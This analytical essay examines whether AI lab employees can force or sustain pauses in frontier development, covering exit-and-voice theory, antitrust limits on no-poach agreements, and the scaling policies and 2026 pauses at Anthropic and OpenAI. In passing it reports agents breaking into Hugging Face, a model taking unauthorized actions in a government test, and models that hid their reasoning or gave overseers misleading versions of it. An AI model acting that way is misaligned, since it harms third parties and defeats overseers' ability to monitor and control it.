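Hirschman predicted that managers would pay more attention to people who could leave. The super PAC dispute fits this well, because OpenAI's researchers had excellent job offers and the company responded quickly. But it is weak evidence, since OpenAI might have published the same statement to avoid embarrassment in Washington, even if it had expected no researchers to resign. A better test would compare similar demands from staff who could and could not leave easily, and nobody seems to have done this.

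The October dismissals show the limit of the prediction. Korbak, Wang and Balesni could presumably find other work in AI safety, but that gave them no power over managers who were willing to lose them, as Clark and colleagues' model would predict. An outside option can still make someone more willing to speak up, since losing her job will hurt her less, but it doesn't make the company more likely to listen.

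A research engineer on an H-1B visa risks more by speaking up, because losing her job could also mean leaving the country. She may stay silent even if she fully agrees with colleagues who could more easily leave for another job. Managers who hear only from those colleagues could then underestimate how widespread the concern is.

Hirschman's later observation about East Germany, that departures can prompt those who remain to speak up, fits the events of September 2026 better. Hubinger and Marks stated their fears more bluntly after Coxon left, and both kept their jobs, as far as is known. Sharma's resignation from the same company had no such effect, so an organizer can't rely on a departure to encourage others to speak.

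After Coxon's resignation, a worried researcher at Anthropic knew that some of the most senior people around her shared her fears, which probably made her more willing to sign a later mass-resignation threat. The dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees there less willing to sign one first. A conditional pledge that kept names secret would protect early signatories better than anything in SB 53.

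## Can staff hold a lab to a pause, and who leaves when it pauses?

When a lab pauses, capabilities researchers who want to keep building may leave, and staff who worry about safety may leave if it resumes too soon. The capabilities researchers don't need a pledge or letter, since each of them can take a rival's offer and carry on with the work, so the lab may start losing them in the first month. The staff worried about safety have to act together at the moment managers decide to resume.

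Suppose, as an invented example, that a paused lab loses 20 builders a month, and that 60 safety-minded researchers would resign if it resumed before finishing its tests. If the tests need two more months, the lab would lose 40 people by waiting and 60 by resuming, so managers who consider only the number of departures will wait. If the tests need four more months, the lab would lose 80 people by waiting, so those managers will resume. Safety-minded staff can therefore protect a short pause much more easily than a long one.

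### Why a pause may drive builders away

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong post written after OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, describes a hypothetical lab that stops training frontier models overnight. Managers have to move senior people into other jobs, and some staff have nothing to do and fear dismissal. The post suggests that the backlash could be as large as the one at OpenAI.

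Capabilities researchers often have high status and long service, so they can rally their colleagues. They also know things that would speed up a rival. A lab that expects to lose them if it pauses has a strong reason never to pause, and labs that do pause will keep losing people to labs that don't. A rival that hires these researchers may sooner reach the capability level that made the first lab pause, and may not pause there itself. Those who stay could also break the pause by quietly continuing the work.

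The post's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how labs govern themselves. The comparison with 2023 probably overstates the danger, because employees then had a job guarantee for everyone and a popular leader to follow. But capable people do leave places that move too slowly for them, as Shazeer left Google. How many would leave probably depends on why the lab paused. Many builders might welcome a pause after a frightening accident but resent one that managers based only on a forecast.

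### What it would take to keep them

The post recommends giving staff early warning, perhaps with an internal prediction market on whether a pause will happen within some period. This would be easy at a private company. At a company with publicly traded shares, such as Anthropic since November, knowledge of a coming pause would probably count as inside information. Staff who had it could not lawfully sell their shares until the company announced the pause, though they would expect the price to fall. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes telling every recruit that a pause will come someday, which avoids most of this difficulty because the warning gives no date.

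Labs could also assign each employee a "pause role", a second project to join if frontier work stops. Commenters on the post disagreed about how hard this would be. One commenter could think of few large companies that had suddenly changed what they worked on. Another replied that software companies reorganize all the time, and that people who run servers or clean data would hardly notice the change. A third thought pause roles would work only if safety research was already a large share of the lab's work. Builders who dislike safety research might accept work on narrow systems, such as protein-folding models, but someone who joined a lab to build AGI may not.

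Paid leave, which the post suggests could last for years, is expensive but affordable. If 500 builders each earn $2 million a year, keeping them all at home for a year costs $1 billion, while the pause in the earlier invented example cost the lab $30 billion. A commenter objected that the lab would spend its savings on idle people while it lost its lead, and that keeping scarce experts off the market works only until tens of thousands of newcomers have learned the same skills. Paid leave also doesn't stop researchers from joining a rival. Google DeepMind can put some British staff on garden leave, but a researcher in California can resign on any day of her paid leave and start at a rival the next. A bonus payable at the end of the pause would give her a reason to wait. Paying it at the start would be riskier for the lab, because since January 2026 California has restricted contracts that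 make workers repay money if they quit.

Another commenter recommended that labs pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if capabilities work stopped, and a reply suggested buying back the shares that staff already held. Together these would remove much of the financial reason to oppose a pause, but it is too late for the richest labs. Buying back the shares of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, at an average of $40 million each, would cost more than $200 billion. A young lab could still afford it. But staff with cash instead of unvested shares would also find it easier to leave, whether or not they supported a pause.

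### Why labs can't simply agree not to hire each other's staff

The simplest remedy would be for the leading labs to promise not to recruit from a lab that pauses, but that promise would probably be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law treats companies that compete for the same workers much like companies that compete for the same customers, and such an agreement takes away the outside offers that workers use to get better pay.

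In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, and settled with them the same day. Pairs of these companies had promised not to cold-call each other's employees. The department objected that the promises covered all employees, not just those working on joint projects, and deprived them of information and better jobs. The settlement barred the companies from making such agreements for five years. Employees then brought their own case, and in 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement between about 64,000 of them and four of the companies. Since 2016 the department has also treated agreements not to hire as possible crimes when they aren't part of a legitimate collaboration, although it has struggled to win convictions.

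Labs could answer that they wanted to prevent a catastrophe, not hold down pay. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that anyone who thinks competition is dangerous must make that case to Congress. A narrow no-poach promise might survive if a legitimate joint project needed it. For example, two labs that tested models together could perhaps agree not to poach the people on that project. A promise covering every researcher in the industry would be much harder to defend.

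An agreement among competitors to pause could also raise antitrust problems, since they would be agreeing to hold back products. This is presumably why Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Congress could permit both the pause and limits on hiring, but the administration has been hostile to the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't, Axios reported.

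Without an agreement, each lab may still decide on its own not to recruit from a paused competitor, but it would give up good researchers whom a less scrupulous rival could then hire.

### A paused lab and a rival that continues

The figures in this example are invented. Labs A and B have 500 capabilities researchers each, and Lab C has 100. Lab A pauses alone for six months. At the end of each month, 20 of its researchers resign and 15 of them join Lab B, where they are 80 percent as productive as before. Lab B therefore adds the equivalent of 12 researchers each month.

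In the next column, A and B pause together. Researchers who want to leave can then go only to Lab C, which has room for six new people a month, three from each lab. In the last column, Lab C has a very rich backer and hires 40 a month, 20 from each lab.

| | A pauses alone | A and B pause, C hires 6 a month | A and B pause, C hires 40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research done in six months (normally 6,600 researcher-months) | 3,780 | 672 | 1,080 |
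| Researchers left at Lab A | 380 | 482 | 380 |
| Lab B's capacity afterwards, in researchers | 572 | 482 | 380 |
| Lab C's capacity afterwards, in researchers | 100 | 129 | 292 |

When Lab A pauses alone, the researchers who leave undo little of the slowdown. The pause removes 3,000 researcher-months of work, and those who join Lab B restore only 180. Their departure does far more damage to Lab A's position against Lab B. If Lab A started three months ahead, it would end the pause three months behind even if nobody left. With the departures, it ends about 3.4 months behind and restarts with 380 researchers against a rival with the capacity of 572, so the gap keeps growing. A lab's managers can therefore have good reason to fear a pause even if it would slow the field considerably.

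A shared pause removes most of that fear. Labs A and B keep nearly all their staff and restart level, and the field does about a tenth of its normal research. But the result depends on which labs stay out. In the last column, Lab C stays out and almost triples its capacity. If it is also the least careful of the three, the pause has moved builders to the worst of the three places for them to work.

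### Anthropic's promise to pause

Safety-minded staff can hold a lab to a pause more easily if the lab has clearly promised one. Anthropic (2023) made one of the clearest promises in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. An exception allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe.

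The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 required some models to be protected against theft under a standard called ASL-3. If a model in training became at least as capable as one of these, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also promised to prepare its staff for such pauses. But Anthropic already stated in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

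Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced these promises with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could make AI progress twice as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that case and Anthropic cannot. Neither promise applies if a rival keeps pace and can't make that case either.

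Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in its announcement. It said its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a crossing did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said that Washington had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic added in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoided tying the company "to the mast". In Schelling's terms, a commitment ties its maker in this way, so the board member was describing the loss of a commitment as an advantage.

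There seems to be no public record of staff resigning over the change or writing a letter against it. Sharma left Anthropic that month, but before the new policy took effect. Coxon joined after Anthropic had dropped the promise. He considered Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The broken promise evidently did not deter even a researcher worried enough to give up his career in AI.

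Staff may have objected in private. Many probably also agreed with the company's reasoning, which closely resembles the reason worried researchers give for staying in their jobs, that someone less careful would otherwise do the work. The timing also helped managers, because they rewrote the promise before it required them to stop anything, so nobody had to choose that week between resigning and working on a forbidden training run. Staff who want to enforce such a promise would have to treat a change in its wording as a breach, because the promise may no longer cover a dangerous model by the time one appears.

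The new policy gives most employees the full risk reports, whereas they used to get summaries of the company's safety reports. They can also report violations of the policy to more than one person. But training a dangerous model to keep up with a reckless rival would not necessarily be a violation. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, which leaves the decision with managers.

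Anthropic used that freedom within months. Nolan found that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by its Mythos 5 model during a British government test. So a lab can pause without a binding promise, but its staff then have no commitment to cite if they think it has restarted too early.

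### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI announced its own pause on August 18, about a month after it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Several kinds of work had stopped for different lengths of time, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and an update it published eight days later.

| What stopped | For how long |
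|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | OpenAI restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly and then reviewed each workload |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Many training and testing jobs involving Astra, its next model | Until OpenAI had moved each one to more secure systems |
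| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on August 26 |

Smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, much like the idea of pause roles. The company said the measures had been very costly and caused long delays, and it estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

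Staff had not publicly asked for this pause. Their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for help from the government, and the first stoppages had begun by the time it was published. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, said in August that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Roon, an X account widely believed to belong to an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for the petition. The petition may have helped managers slow down for longer, but the break-in gave them a much more pressing reason to do so.

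A written promise probably mattered as well. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's safety policy had committed it to pause development at that level. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in alone. But on the day it announced the pause, the company said it was rewriting its safety policy. It is reasonable to update a policy that dates largely from 2023, but OpenAI's staff would do well to compare the new promise with the old one.

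Fear of losing researchers may have contributed to OpenAI's pause. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that without a pause even more researchers would leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios does not give their reasons for leaving, and Freedman is an outsider, so the idea that OpenAI's managers feared more departures is an informed guess.

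The opposite fear, that builders would leave, does not seem to have come true. Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta that August, but nothing published links this to the pause. The pause lasted two weeks, which is hardly long enough to find a new job, and builders still had plenty to do and could expect to resume soon. So the episode is weak evidence of whether they would stay through six months without frontier work. Anthropic had also paused some training that summer, which might have made it less attractive to departing builders, but it disclosed this only around the start of September, too late to reassure OpenAI's managers.

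OpenAI resumed in stages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported on August 26 that some research was slowly restarting under the new controls. Two days later the company began training a more powerful model, though it is unclear whether this was the run it had been holding back. It released Astra on September 3. No joint staff threat to leave over the restart seems to have become public.

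Outsiders disagreed about how much the pause was worth. Toner thought it was a good sign, because a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than delay for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted pacing that others could predict and verify. Staff would find Adler's approach easier to enforce, because under Toner's they would have to agree on whether the lab had met the standard before they could object to a restart.

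### The models that staff do not want to release

By November the argument inside the labs had shifted to unreleased models. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or made up a misleading version for the people checking it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first and no longer understood how serious the risks were.

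Two dozen anonymous sources can show that a dispute exists, but not how many of the labs' thousands of employees would act on it. Their fears are consistent with what senior researchers have written under their own names, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

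By December 5 no joint threat to resign seems to have followed, and neither lab appears to have announced a new pause. Staff had had only eleven days to organize a threat, and many at Anthropic could not yet sell their shares, which a pause might devalue.

The sources wanted different things, which would make a joint demand harder to write. A lab could satisfy those who object to release by keeping its best model for its own use and selling only limited access to it. Builders would have little reason to leave, since they could keep working and use a more powerful model than anyone outside. But the lab could also use that model to develop its successor, so AI development might not slow at all. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

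Staff who want a pause would therefore have to ask for limits on training and internal use as well as on release. They would also have to do much of the checking, because customers can see when a lab stops releasing models but not whether it has stopped training them.
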